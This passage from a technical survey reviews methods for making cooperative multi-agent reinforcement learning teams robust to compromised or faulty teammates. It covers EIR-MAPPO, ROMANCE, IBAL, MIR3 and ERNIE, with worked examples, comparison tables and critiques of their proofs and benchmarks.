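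A second Q-function scores the actions that the agents choose, before any replacement. If warehouse robots A and B both choose to lift the crate, and A believes with probability 0.1 that B will sort instead, the chosen joint action is worth 9. The executed joint action is worth 10 if B lifts and 0 if B sorts. The policy updates use the value of the executed action because it matches what happened in the simulator.

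Li and colleagues show that both updates are contractions, so repeated updates converge. The proof requires exact Bayesian updating and a finite set of possible beliefs, although a belief can normally take any value between 0 and 1.

### Training the policy, the belief and the adversary

The resulting algorithm is EIR-MAPPO, short for ex interim robust MAPPO. Training repeats the following steps:

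1. The simulator samples the types. Half of all episodes have no adversary, and in the other half one randomly chosen agent is adversarial.
2. At each time step, every agent's belief network combines the new observation with its memory of earlier ones and outputs probabilities that agents are adversarial. The agent's policy uses these probabilities when it chooses an action.
3. If an agent is adversarial, the adversary network supplies the action that the simulator executes.
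4. The algorithm updates the policy, the adversary, the critic and the belief network from the recorded episodes.

A network has to estimate the belief because Bayes' rule requires knowledge of the other agents' policies, which an agent does not have in use. In training, the simulator knows the true types, so the belief network can learn from labelled examples. For one agent with true type θ and estimated probability b, its loss is

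−θ log b − (1 − θ) log(1 − b).

If the agent is adversarial, the loss is 1.20 at b = 0.3 and 0.14 at b = 0.87. During deployment, the network receives no labels and its weights stay fixed, but its output still changes as the history grows.

The critic learns by reducing the square of the usual error,

R(s, ā) + γ Q(s′, ā′, b′) − Q(s, ā, b).

The paper prints this with the signs of both Q terms reversed. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and both Q-values equal to 10, the correct error is 0, but the printed formula gives 2. A critic trained to minimise the printed error would learn the negative of the return, so the formula is presumably a misprint.

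The types also act as switches on the policy updates. With Â as the estimated advantage, agent i contributes

(1 − θᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | Hᵢ, bᵢ) Â

to the defenders' update and

−θᵢ ∇ log π̂ᵢ(âᵢ | Hᵢ, θ) Â

to the adversary's. Suppose both robots choose to lift, the adversary makes B sort, and the team earns 0. Without the switch, the policy would learn from B's experience that lifting is a bad choice, even though B never lifted. Since B's type is 1, the factor 1 − θᵢ removes B's choice from the defenders' update. The outcome still teaches A's policy about lifting beside an adversary, and it teaches the adversary that sorting does harm.

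In theory, the adversary should learn much faster than the defenders, as in the two-speed training described earlier. Li and colleagues update the adversary more often but give both sides the same learning rate, because a higher rate made the adversary unstable in one of the test games. The adversary learns in every round, while the other networks learn only in every fifth round, or every tenth in the simplest game. The extra updates also make up for the adversary's shortage of data, since an average episode with a team of four contains 3.5 cooperative agents and only 0.5 adversarial ones.

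The method should work with other actor-critic algorithms, but the researchers advise against using it with MADDPG. MADDPG's policies are deterministic, and the equilibrium may require random ones.

### Tests in three games

The comparison included MAPPO, MADDPG, M3DDPG and RMAAC, which is designed for observation uncertainty. It also included EAR-MAPPO (ex ante robust MAPPO), which is EIR-MAPPO without the belief, and an ideal version called True Type, whose agents know the types.

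The simplest test is a matrix game in which two agents act together 100 times. In one state they succeed by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. An agent facing an adversary can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds half the time, so the maximum return under attack is 50.

This game shows why averaging over types can work badly. Suppose each success earns 1. Two agents that always follow a shared convention earn 100, but an adversary that knows the convention reduces the return to 0. Agents that always randomise earn 50 in both cases. If half of all episodes contain an adversary, as in training, both policies average 50. An agent that followed the convention until its partner broke it, then randomised, would average close to 75.

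In Level-Based Foraging, four agents had to cooperate to collect food on a 12 × 12 grid. The researchers switched off collisions so that an adversary could not block the other agents, which means the test excludes an obvious form of sabotage.

In the StarCraft task, four marines fought three enemies, and the adversary could not shoot its own side. Even if the adversary contributed nothing, three marines would still face three enemies, so the task tests influence better than the small-team battles described earlier, where losing any unit brought the win rate close to zero.

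Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. They then fixed the defenders' policies and belief networks and used PPO to train a new adversary for each agent in turn. In all three games, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum return possible under attack, which was 50 in the matrix game, 1 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It did about as well as True Type and clearly better than the other methods.

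Its clean performance was similar to MAPPO's, perhaps partly because during training the researchers kept policies that improved robustness without lowering the clean return.

The StarCraft replays suggest how the methods differed. Against MADDPG and M3DDPG, the adversary drew two marines out of the battle by walking downwards, which left the last one facing three enemies. EAR-MAPPO's marines sometimes retreated at the right moment, but they split their fire between two targets. In one battle, the adversary moved forward and two damaged marines retreated as if help were coming, leaving a badly damaged teammate to die. EIR-MAPPO's marines concentrated their fire, and a healthy marine moved forward to shield two weak ones.

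A broader test averaged the returns over four kinds of attack:

- an adversary trained against the policy under test
- an adversary trained against a different method
- an agent that acted at random
- noise in one agent's observations, at three strengths.

EIR-MAPPO's average was 5.81% higher than the baselines' in the matrix game, 5.88% higher in foraging and 25.45% higher in StarCraft. These averages can hide a large difference in the worst case. If two methods both earn 20 under each of nine mild attacks, but one earns 20 and the other 5 under a tenth, their averages differ by only 8%. In the matrix game, deterministic policies and attacks also sometimes produced high returns by chance. EIR-MAPPO was robust to noisy observations without training on them, although researchers dispute whether such robustness carries over in general.

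The comparison with EAR-MAPPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the belief, but it may also reflect a difference in memory. According to the published settings, all the MAPPO variants used a feed-forward policy network, which normally has no memory of earlier observations. EIR-MAPPO's belief network was recurrent, so it could remember them. Testing EAR-MAPPO with a recurrent policy would show how much of the gain comes from memory alone.

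M3DDPG was at a disadvantage for a different reason, because it trains agents to handle only small shifts. The researchers used the largest shift at which it still learned to cooperate fully, which was 0.1 in the matrix game and in foraging but only 0.01 in StarCraft.

### When evidence comes too late

Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante policy as time goes to infinity, meaning that it eventually does at least as well whatever the true types are. They argue that the belief converges to the truth, and that an agent that knows the types can always do at least as well as one that relies on the prior.

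The result covers only the return from that point on, and leaves out whatever the agent lost while it was learning. In the ten-step example the loss was small. But suppose the first deviation costs A 100 instead of 10, perhaps because the crate falls on it. The policy that takes risks until it sees a deviation then expects

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100 + 54) = 56.2,

which is less than the 60 from always playing safe. A well-trained belief-based policy would take this into account and avoid the risk, but then it would gain nothing from its belief.

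Convergence of the belief also requires adversarial and cooperative agents to behave differently. An adversary that always cooperated would be harmless, but it may cooperate only until a decisive moment. Suppose rewards are ten times larger on the tenth and last step, so the risky action gives a reward of 100 or −100 and the safe one gives 60. If A trusts its partner throughout, an adversary can cooperate for nine steps and deviate on the last, leaving A with a total of 90 − 100 = −10.

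With a correct belief, A would play safe on the last step. If adversaries always behave this way, nine cooperative steps are no evidence about the partner's type, so the belief stays at 0.3. However, a belief network trained only against adversaries that deviate early would treat those nine steps as near proof of loyalty, and A would take the risk.

EIR-MAPPO's training offers some protection against an adversary that hides by cooperating before it betrays the team, because the training adversary keeps adapting to the current belief network. The test adversaries also trained against the final belief network, so they could have learned to hide. But PPO may fail to discover this strategy, because cooperating first raises the team's return before the betrayal lowers it. EIR-MAPPO did about as well as True Type, so the test adversaries seem to have gained little from concealment in these games.

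*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes a similar problem among agents that send one another messages. A filter removes harmful messages, but it can quickly become less effective once malicious agents know about it and change their attacks. The paper proposes treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game and building a collection of policies for each side. At each stage, an algorithm computes an equilibrium among the policies collected so far, which discourages the defender from tailoring its policy to a single attacker.

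In *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (2026), supervisors form beliefs from the actions that teams report to them. A compromised team can misreport its actions, so it may not need to behave well to avoid suspicion. EIR-MAPPO's agents rely on their own observations, so false reports affect them only if those observations include messages.

### Convergence and the number of attackers

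Li and colleagues also prove that training converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1. The proof requires the learning rates to shrink over time and the defenders' rate to become negligible compared with the adversary's, but the experiments used fixed, equal rates. They argue that updating the adversary more often serves the same purpose, but a constant five or ten adversary updates per defender update does not make the defenders' rate negligible.

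The proof also assumes that every combination of types has a globally stable equilibrium, one that learning reaches from any starting point. The crate game breaks this assumption when both robots are cooperative, because training can settle on either lifting or sorting. The matrix game breaks it too, because it has two stable conventions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that convergence without restrictive assumptions, and from finite data, remains an open problem.

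The model allows only one attacker, which keeps the number of cases small. The equations extend easily to several attackers, but each added case leaves less training for the others. Even with one attacker, a given agent is adversarial in 12.5% of training episodes in a team of four and in only 2.5% in a team of 20.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that methods that train on many separate attack scenarios may explore each one too little, so the adversaries remain weak and the defenders never learn to resist strong ones. It names EIR-MAPPO as one such method, but its main experiments do not include EIR-MAPPO and so don't test whether the objection applies to it. The paper also concedes that training against worst-case adversaries may work better when there are few scenarios, as in a team of four with at most one attacker.

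A fixed type also describes faults poorly when they move from agent to agent, which is the condition where MARTA did better than the fixed-type method.

### Learning without a prior

Later work drops some of these assumptions. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) reports that Nika and colleagues (2024) extended the Bayesian framework to games in which agents may have different rewards and several agents, up to a set number, may be corrupted. The 2026 paper's own method requires neither a prior over types nor training labels. A central controller plans a joint action at every step, and a fixed but unknown group of compromised agents may replace their part of the plan. The controller sees the states and rewards but not the executed actions, and it never tries to identify the compromised agents.

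As in the earlier models, the order of moves determines whether randomising can help. A deterministic policy is enough if the attackers see the planned joint action before they act, but may not be if they don't.

The controller learns during real use, so it sees only the attacks that the adversary chooses to make. Let v* be the best worst-case return that any policy can guarantee, W the worst-case return of the current policy, and m its expected return against the attack actually under way. The controller's security shortfall is then

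v* − W = (v* − m) + (m − W).

The controller can estimate m from the rewards it receives. But m − W depends on attacks that have not happened, which no algorithm can always infer from those rewards.

Suppose robot A can carry parcels through a left or a right aisle, and compromised robot B can block one of them, but A doesn't know which. If B never blocks either aisle, A delivers every parcel, and its records look the same whichever aisle is vulnerable. No matter how A divides 100 trips between the aisles, at least one aisle gets 50 or more. If that is the aisle B can block, B could have blocked at least half of A's trips, even though none failed. The paper proves a general version of this result, which holds even if the controller knows which agent is compromised.

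EIR-MAPPO avoids this obstacle by training in a simulator, where the adversary can try harmful actions without doing real damage. The team therefore learns to withstand only attacks that the simulator can represent and the adversary finds.

For learning in real use, the 2026 paper gives an algorithm whose total security shortfall over K episodes is, on average, at most proportional to

H² S √(A K),

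plus the sum of the gaps m − W, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. If the adversary always attacks as harmfully as it can, the gaps are zero, and four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average shortfall. The algorithm is not yet practical for large teams, because A grows exponentially with the number of agents and one of its steps has no known efficient solution.

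## Training with many attackers or with none

A simulator lets a team practise against attacks that do no real damage, but the team may learn to beat only the attacker it practised with. If the compromised robot in the earlier two-door game always blocks the left door, the two defenders learn to leave by the right door and earn 10 every time. They then earn 0 against an attacker that blocks the right door.

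Adding the second attacker to training doesn't solve this by itself. If each attacker appears in half the games, always using the right door earns 5 on average, while two separate coin flips earn 2.5. Training for the average therefore favours the fixed choice, although its worst case is 0 and the coin flips guarantee 2.5. The attackers have to change as the team does, so that a team settling on one door soon meets an attacker that blocks it.

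### An evolving set of attackers

In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train StarCraft teams against a changing collection of attackers. Their method, ROMANCE, lets each attacker change 4 to 8 actions per battle, depending on the map. Changing two agents' actions in the same step counts as two changes. The limit keeps attackers from destroying the team completely, and they can save their changes for the moments when they do the most harm.

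An attacker learns only which agent to attack and when. The victim then takes the action with the lowest value under its own Q-function. For a fixed team, Yuan and colleagues prove that the best choice of victims and times is the solution to an ordinary MDP. Its state includes the number of attacks left, its actions are to attack one of the N agents or nobody, and its reward is the negative of the team's. The attacker of a five-agent team therefore has six options per step. But the lowest-value rule can miss damage that takes several steps, such as a hijacked robot blocking a doorway.

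A learner with few strikes tends to use them all at the start. ROMANCE therefore penalises an attacker for departing from a reference policy that rarely attacks. The probability of each choice is then proportional to

p_ref(choice) × exp(Q(choice) / c),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy attacks 10% of the time, so each of five agents has a probability of 0.02 and "nobody" has 0.9. Let c be 1 and every other choice be worth 1. The attacker strikes a given agent with probability 13% if the strike is worth 3, and with probability 75% if it is worth 6.

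ROMANCE also gives the attackers a bonus for differing from one another. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each attacker's choices and the group's average choices. A pair of attackers scores 0 if both always strike the same agent and ln 2, about 0.69, if they always strike different agents. The measure uses only states in which at least one attacker strikes.

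Training keeps an archive of attackers and repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm selects a group from the archive, favouring attackers with a high quality score, which is higher the more an attacker lowers the current team's return.
2. It trains the selected attackers against the fixed team, to do more harm and to differ from one another.
3. It compares each resulting attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ by more than a threshold, the new attacker joins. Otherwise the algorithm keeps one of the two at random.
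4. If the archive is over capacity, the oldest attacker leaves.
5. The team trains with QMIX while the attackers stay fixed.

The archive should keep the team from forgetting early attacks, but only for a while, because it drops its oldest attacker however dangerous that attacker is. Yuan and colleagues also prove that defending against a fixed, deterministic attacker is an ordinary Dec-POMDP, which any cooperative method can tackle. This result justifies step 5 but doesn't show that the alternation between attackers and team ever converges.

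ROMANCE was compared with ordinary QMIX, with training under random attacks, and with two methods from single-agent learning, RARL and RAP. RARL trains against one adversary. RAP draws an attacker at random from a population but does nothing to make the attackers differ. The table gives win rates averaged over six StarCraft maps, with five training runs per map.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Unseen learned attackers |
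|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| One adversary (RARL) | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Population (RAP) | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against one adversary gave the lowest clean performance. Those teams also did worse than ordinary QMIX teams under random attacks, as one would expect if they had specialised in a single opponent. Training against a population of adversaries helped, and ROMANCE's changes helped about as much again. Diversity seems to account for part of this, since teams on one map did worse when the weight on diversity was zero or nearly zero.

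The "unseen" attackers came from extra runs of ROMANCE's own algorithm. Like the attackers used in training, they struck a few times per battle and forced the lowest-value action. This is a fair test of whether the team had memorised particular attackers, but it favours ROMANCE over the other methods.

A second test varied the budget of changed actions. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, the teams had trained against a budget of 8. When tested with that budget, ROMANCE teams won 82% of battles and RAP teams won 64%. With a budget of 14, ROMANCE teams won 42% and RAP teams won 14%.

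In replays from the map with a Medivac, the unit that heals others, the ordinary team charged without its Marauder when an attack drew it away. The ROMANCE team had learned to retreat and wait for the Marauder to return. When an attack stopped the Medivac from healing, healthy ROMANCE soldiers moved in front of badly damaged ones.

### Any group of up to K agents

ROMANCE's budget doesn't let an attacker control one agent for a whole battle, or several at once for long. Phan, Gabor and colleagues instead varied the number of adversaries in the team during training, first in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) and then in a 2021 method, RADAR. Yuan and colleagues describe RADAR as learning through adversarial value decomposition. QMIX also uses value decomposition.

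Varying the number of adversaries during training should prepare a team for an attack of unknown size, but it adds many cases. A team of ten has 56 possible groups of up to two adversaries, counting the empty group, and 176 of up to three. ROMANCE uses a single attack budget and trains the team against different ways of using it.

In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) look for policies that account for an unknown group of corrupted agents. After deployment, an attacker may corrupt any group of up to K agents and make them do anything. The solution they look for is an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, in which, roughly, no agent could do better under the attack by changing only its own policy.

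This changes the solution of the crate game. Suppose an attacker may take over either robot. If both robots plan to lift, the attacker can take over B and make it sort, and the team earns 0. If A plans to sort and B plans to lift, the team earns at least 4 whichever robot is attacked. The team can do better with random policies. If A lifts one time in six and B lifts half the time, the team earns 5 on average under any attack on one robot. No pair of policies guarantees a higher average, but with this pair the team also averages only 5 when nobody attacks, half its usual 10.

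Nika and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games, in which the agents' rewards may differ, but not every such equilibrium is a good one. With K = 0 there is no attacker and a robust equilibrium is just an ordinary equilibrium, so in the crate game both robots sorting for 6 would qualify, and so would both lifting for 10.

They offer two algorithms. The first uses a model of the rewards and transitions and provably converges under standard assumptions, but they present it as a proof of concept. The practical one is adversarially robust training (ART), in which each agent learns independently by stochastic gradient descent ascent. The defenders repeatedly take small steps to increase an objective that the attacker takes small steps to decrease.

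Such steps don't always lead to an equilibrium. Suppose the return is xy, where the defender controls x and the attacker controls y. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the pair moves from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2). Each step takes it about 0.5% further from the equilibrium. So practical evidence matters more for ART than the convergence proof does. Nika and colleagues report that ART made agents more resilient in both cooperative games and games with mixed interests.

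An attacker may also want something other than the team's failure. A hijacked warehouse robot might be stealing parcels and causing delays only as a side effect. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (2026) extends hidden types to this case with a continuum of types, each representing a different objective. Because no algorithm can train on infinitely many types, the method groups adversarial policies into a finite number of types by how they perform against a reference team. It then searches for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response given that agent's beliefs, which follow from what it has seen.

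Grouping attackers by performance can put two attackers in the same group even though the team needs opposite responses to them. For example, an attacker that blocks the left door and one that blocks the right may do equal damage.

### Keeping the task learnable

A team learns nothing from an attacker that is too strong. If the attacker can block both doors, the defenders earn 0 whatever they do, and no change to their policies looks better than any other. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* identifies this as the main reason adversarial training has had little success outside zero-sum games. In a cooperative game, the adversarial objective rewards agents for sabotaging their own task, which halts learning. The paper therefore allows only the rational adversaries described earlier. ROMANCE instead limits how many times the attacker can strike.

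Lee and colleagues also train teams against the two attacks described earlier. Their method WALL trains a QMIX team against Wolfpack attacks. Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), introduced in 2026, trains a team against the attack that splits it into two groups.

IBAL draws new groups at random for every episode. The size of the smaller group is also random, from 0 to K, and K is never more than half the team. At each step, the attacker replaces actions in the smaller group with a probability drawn from a range between 1/K and an upper limit. The limit rises by 10% whenever the team's success rate is at least 80%, so if K is 4 and the limit starts at 0.25, it reaches 1 after fifteen increases. On maps where K is 1, the probability is always 1, and the smaller group is empty in about half the episodes. The attacker replaces no actions in those episodes and one agent's action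 at every step in the others.

In tests with one unit disabled, a larger K generally helped, but too large a K made the attack so severe that the team learned less. With eight marines, leaving out either the hidden observations or the replaced actions greatly lowered the win rate. IBAL teams also learned new tactics. When the attack drove the Medivac away, damaged soldiers walked to it, waited for healing and returned to the fight.

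### Penalising dependence on the past

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* presents MIR3, a method that trains without any attacker. It maximises the average of

Σ [ r_t − λ I(h_t; a_t) ], summed over time steps t,

where h_t is the agents' histories, a_t their joint action and λ the weight of the penalty. I is the mutual information between the histories and the joint action. The exact value is too hard to compute, so MIR3 penalises an estimate of an upper bound. When a teammate fails, the failure reaches the other agents through their observations and so through their histories. An agent that depends less on its history should be harder to mislead.

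Suppose robot B walks to the left or right end of a shelf with equal probability, and robot A sees where it goes. The team earns 10 if A goes to the correct end and 0 otherwise. In normal use, the correct end is where B stands. A compromised B always stands at the wrong end. If A follows B with probability x, the mutual information between their choices is 1 − H(x) bits, where H(x) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. The table shows the policies that maximise the penalised reward in normal training.

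| λ | A follows B | Reward, B reliable | Reward, B compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 67% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Very large | 50% | 5 | 5 |

The main objection to MIR3 is that an agent that responds less to its teammates can coordinate less well with them. In this example, clean performance falls by a point for every point gained under attack. A policy that tracked B's record over several rounds and stopped following B after a few failures would do better in the long run than any row of the table. But the penalty discourages such a policy, because A's actions would depend on A's history. Under EIR-MAPPO, by contrast, agents use their history to work out which teammates to trust.

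Much of what agents learn from one another in a simulator may be unnecessary for the task. The penalty acts as an information bottleneck, which encourages a policy to use only as much information as it needs to earn its reward. The penalty can also be written as the average divergence between the policy and the team's overall distribution of actions. In StarCraft, moving towards enemies and shooting them is useful in most situations, so agents that stay close to their usual actions may still fight well when a teammate fails.

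In an experiment with four marines against three, values of λ up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved its clean performance. At higher values, both clean and robust performance collapsed because the agents could no longer use their histories. Both fell at about the same value of λ, so a designer could find the upper limit by measuring clean performance, without simulating an attack.

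### Does the penalty bound the worst case?

The paper claims that maximising the penalised reward maximises a lower bound on robustness. Its objective, J, is the clean return plus the worst-case return averaged over every possible group of adversaries, with an entropy bonus in both parts. The proof rewrites a normal policy as an adversarial one, finds a lower bound on the return of episodes that contain adversaries, and converts this into the mutual information penalty. The result is

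J ≥ the average of Σ [ r_t − λ I(h_t; a_t) ].

This inequality doesn't guarantee any particular return under attack when actions are discrete and no reward is negative, as in the StarCraft tasks. The entropy bonus and the return under attack are then both at least zero, so J is at least as large as the clean return, which is at least as large as the right-hand side. The inequality therefore holds even if an attack reduces the team's return to zero.

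The derivation also has a questionable step. It estimates returns under attack from normal episodes by weighting each reward by the probability of the current action under attack divided by its normal probability. This leaves out the effect of earlier deviations on the state. Suppose B normally drops a crate with probability 0.1 on the first step, and the team earns 10 on the second step only if the crate is intact. An adversary that always drops the crate on the first step and then acts normally reduces the second reward to 0. But the ratio on the second step is 1, so the estimate stays at its normal value of 9. Multiplying by the first step's ratio as well would give the correct value.

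The case for MIR3 therefore rests mainly on its experiments. The researchers added it to MADDPG and QMIX and tested both on six StarCraft tasks, giving the team extra units so that it could still win with one agent compromised. After training, they fixed each team's policies and trained a new adversary to exploit the team, with each agent in turn as the compromised one. They compared MIR3 with ERNIE and RoM-Q, and in the MADDPG tests also with M3DDPG and ROMAX. MIR3 was the most robust method in all six tasks. In the replays, ordinary MADDPG marines followed the adversary forward without shooting, while those trained with MIR3 stayed together and focused their fire. MIR3 also did best with two adversaries in a team of five.

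The robot test used ten e-puck2s in a two-metre square arena and the same gathering task as the tests of adversarial minority influence. The researchers transferred the policies of both defenders and adversaries directly from simulation. The MIR3 team earned 14.29% more reward than the best baseline. In the recorded runs, its nine defenders gathered without following the adversary, while at least one robot followed it under each of the other robust methods. Ordinary MADDPG failed to gather the robots, so some of the improvement may come from better tolerance of real motors and sensors, not only of the adversary.

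### Limiting how sharply a policy changes

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* introduces ERNIE, which makes policies smooth. A policy has a Lipschitz constant L if two inputs that differ by d produce action probabilities whose total difference is at most L × d. With rewards between −1 and 1, observation errors of at most ε then change a policy's return by at most

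2Lε / (1 − γ)².

If γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and L is 0.5, the return changes by at most 1. If L is 10, the bound is 20, the entire range of possible returns. The paper also proves that if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state, a smooth policy with a nearly optimal return exists. But under its bound, halving the permitted L doubles the return the policy may have to give up.

During training, ERNIE searches for the small change in an agent's observation that would most alter its policy's output, then penalises the difference. It uses this change only to calculate the penalty, so no attacker acts in the simulator. To keep training stable, ERNIE frames the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which each policy update accounts for how it would alter the worst-case change.

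A deviating teammate isn't a small observation error, so ERNIE has a separate version for malicious actions. It penalises

max over a′ of [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ]²,

where a′ is any joint action that differs from a in the actions of at most K agents. Checking every such change would take too long, so the algorithm alters one agent's action at a time, choosing the change with the largest effect. K = 1 was enough in the experiments.

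This approach tries to reduce the value gap, whereas RoM-Q uses it as a warning. In the crate game, the team's value falls from 10 to 0 if B sorts while A lifts, so the smoothness penalty is 100. Suppose the penalty halves each value's distance from the average of 5. The values become 7.5 for both lifting, 2.5 for A lifting alone, 4.5 for B lifting alone and 5.5 for both sorting. Both lifting is still the best choice, but the risk of B sorting while A lifts now looks smaller than it is. Any benefit must come from how smoothness changes what a neural network learns across many states.

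The researchers tested this version on four traffic lights in a two-by-two grid, replacing a random light's action with a harmful one in 3% or 5% of cases. Over five training runs, ERNIE earned more reward than both ordinary training and a version that used random perturbations. At these rates most lights behave normally at any moment, so the result is weak evidence of how ERNIE would handle a light that an attacker controls permanently.

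### Cost, clean performance and unfamiliar attacks

Lee and colleagues compared five of these methods. The next table gives each method's average win rate over the six StarCraft maps and its average training time over the four maps on which they timed training.

| Training | No attack | ROMANCE-style attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
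| Ordinary QMIX | 97% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% | 47 hours |
| ERNIE | 97% | 72% | 55% | 7% | 29% | 51 hours |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% | 100 hours |
| WALL | 98% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% | 100 hours |
| IBAL | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% | 56 hours |

Training with ROMANCE partly protects a team against Wolfpack attacks, which also force low-value actions, but training against diverse attackers of one kind gives little protection against another kind. Under the interaction-breaking attack, teams trained with ROMANCE or WALL win 14% of battles, only slightly more than ordinary teams. That attack also hides observations, which neither method trains for. Teams trained with either method also lose most battles when a unit is disabled, even though this hides nothing from the other units.

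IBAL's advantage with a disabled unit may come largely from the length of its attacks. Its teams often train with an agent that contributes nothing for a whole battle, while ROMANCE's attackers change a handful of actions. Lee and colleagues also chose some of IBAL's settings using tests with one unit disabled, so IBAL was partly tuned for that condition. They designed both WALL and IBAL, and they describe the version of ERNIE for observation errors. The table is therefore better evidence about the range of attacks that ROMANCE and WALL cover than about the size of IBAL's lead.

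IBAL also works outside Q-learning. On three maps, ordinary MAPPO teams won between 5% and 11% of battles under the interaction-breaking attack, while teams trained with IBAL won between 95% and 97% and did no worse than ordinary teams when there was no attack.

Robust training needn't reduce clean performance. Gains are hard to detect on the standard StarCraft maps because ordinary teams already win nearly every battle. Lee and colleagues also used SMACv2, which randomizes teams and starting positions. There, IBAL raised the clean win rate from 61% to 78% with one of the game's three races, from 45% to 52% with another and from 55% to 77% with the third. Varied interference may teach a team to cope with unfamiliar situations in general. However, training against a single adversary lowered clean performance in the ROMANCE study.

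MIR3 added the least training time of the methods compared in its own study. It took 11% longer per epoch than MADDPG and 17% longer than QMIX in StarCraft, and 3% longer than MADDPG in the robot task. ERNIE took 43%, 42% and 157% longer in the same three comparisons. Such timings depend heavily on the implementation. For example, ROMAX took 4.6 times as long as MADDPG in the robot task, but Sun and colleagues had measured a factor of only 1.08 in their tests.

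*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* does not compare its method with ROMANCE, and Lee and colleagues do not compare theirs with MIR3, so it remains unclear how much protection a team loses by training without attackers.

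## What robustness tests measure and find

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested an attack or defence they had designed. Li and colleagues (2025) more broadly compared ordinary training methods, which do not prepare a team for disturbances. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives every agent its own network. The 18 tasks were six with robotic hands, six with quadrotor swarms, three in traffic control and three in voltage control.

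The tests covered 13 kinds of uncertainty. Six are the random, greedy and learned action deviations described earlier, each applied either to one agent or to all of them. Another six affect observations in the same pattern. The last changes features of the environment, such as masses and speeds, and its score is the worst of 50 runs.

The researchers also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the network. They changed one at a time, which gave 34 versions. With 18 tasks and five random seeds, that makes 3,060 trained teams, and 27 tests per team bring the total to 82,620 experiments.

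### Robustness and resilience

Of the 27 tests, one measures clean performance, 13 measure robustness and 13 measure resilience. Li and colleagues define the two scores as

robustness = average over u of the expected return while u is active,

resilience = average over u of the expected return after u has ended,

where u is a disturbance. A resilience test starts from the state in which the disturbance left the team and adds no further disturbance.

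Suppose a team of warehouse robots normally earns a reward of 10 per step. While a fault affects their motors, they earn 4 per step, so their return over ten steps is 40, which measures robustness. When the fault ends, crates are blocking an aisle. The robots earn nothing for three steps while they clear it, then earn 10 per step again. Their return over the ten steps after the fault is 70, which measures resilience.

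A team can be robust or resilient without being both. In one test, two quadrotors were resilient but not robust. They drifted away from their goals while their observations were noisy, but reached them once the noise stopped. In another, two quadrotors proved robust by reaching a shared goal despite more and larger obstacles, but failed the resilience test, overshooting the goal when they started close to it with no disturbance. These quadrotors normally started further away, so the test put them in an unfamiliar position, and the overshoot had little to do with damage. The appendix swaps the labels for these two cases.

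Resilience also depends partly on robustness, because a team that was barely affected by the disturbance has less to recover from.

The robustness score is an average, so like the averages in the EIR-MAPPO tests, it can hide a bad worst case and even rank a fragile team above a dependable one. A team with a return of 10 under each of 13 disturbances scores 10, while a team with a return of 12 under twelve of them and zero under the last scores about 11.1. An attacker who can choose the disturbance would reduce the second team's return to zero. The worst result should therefore be reported separately. Averaging over the learned attacks alone would not be enough, because it would still mix attacks on one agent with attacks on all.

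### Clean performance as a guide

For each kind of uncertainty, Li and colleagues measured the correlation between clean performance and performance under disturbance. The correlation was high for mild disturbances and weaker for more damaging ones. They conclude that designers can focus on clean performance if they expect only small disturbances, but need dedicated defences against severe ones.

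Part of this pattern may be statistical. Suppose three teams score 60, 80 and 100 without a disturbance. A mild disturbance that lowers each score by 10% leaves them with 54, 72 and 90, in the same order. A severe one might leave them with 2, 0 and 1, an order that depends mostly on luck. The correlation then disappears because all three teams have failed, not necessarily because robustness requires some other skill. Under mild disturbances, a team that never learned its task will do badly with or without the disturbance, which raises the correlation.

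The pattern is also least certain for disturbed actions, where the link between the damage and the weakening of the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant. The link rose to 0.69 and became significant when the researchers left out MADDPG, whose teams withstood attacks on a single agent unusually well.

### Why MADDPG might resist disturbed actions

None of the three methods was significantly more robust overall, but MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to its exploration method, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so they learn alongside teammates whose actions are always slightly off. MAPPO and HAPPO also explore at first, but their policies become more deterministic as training progresses.

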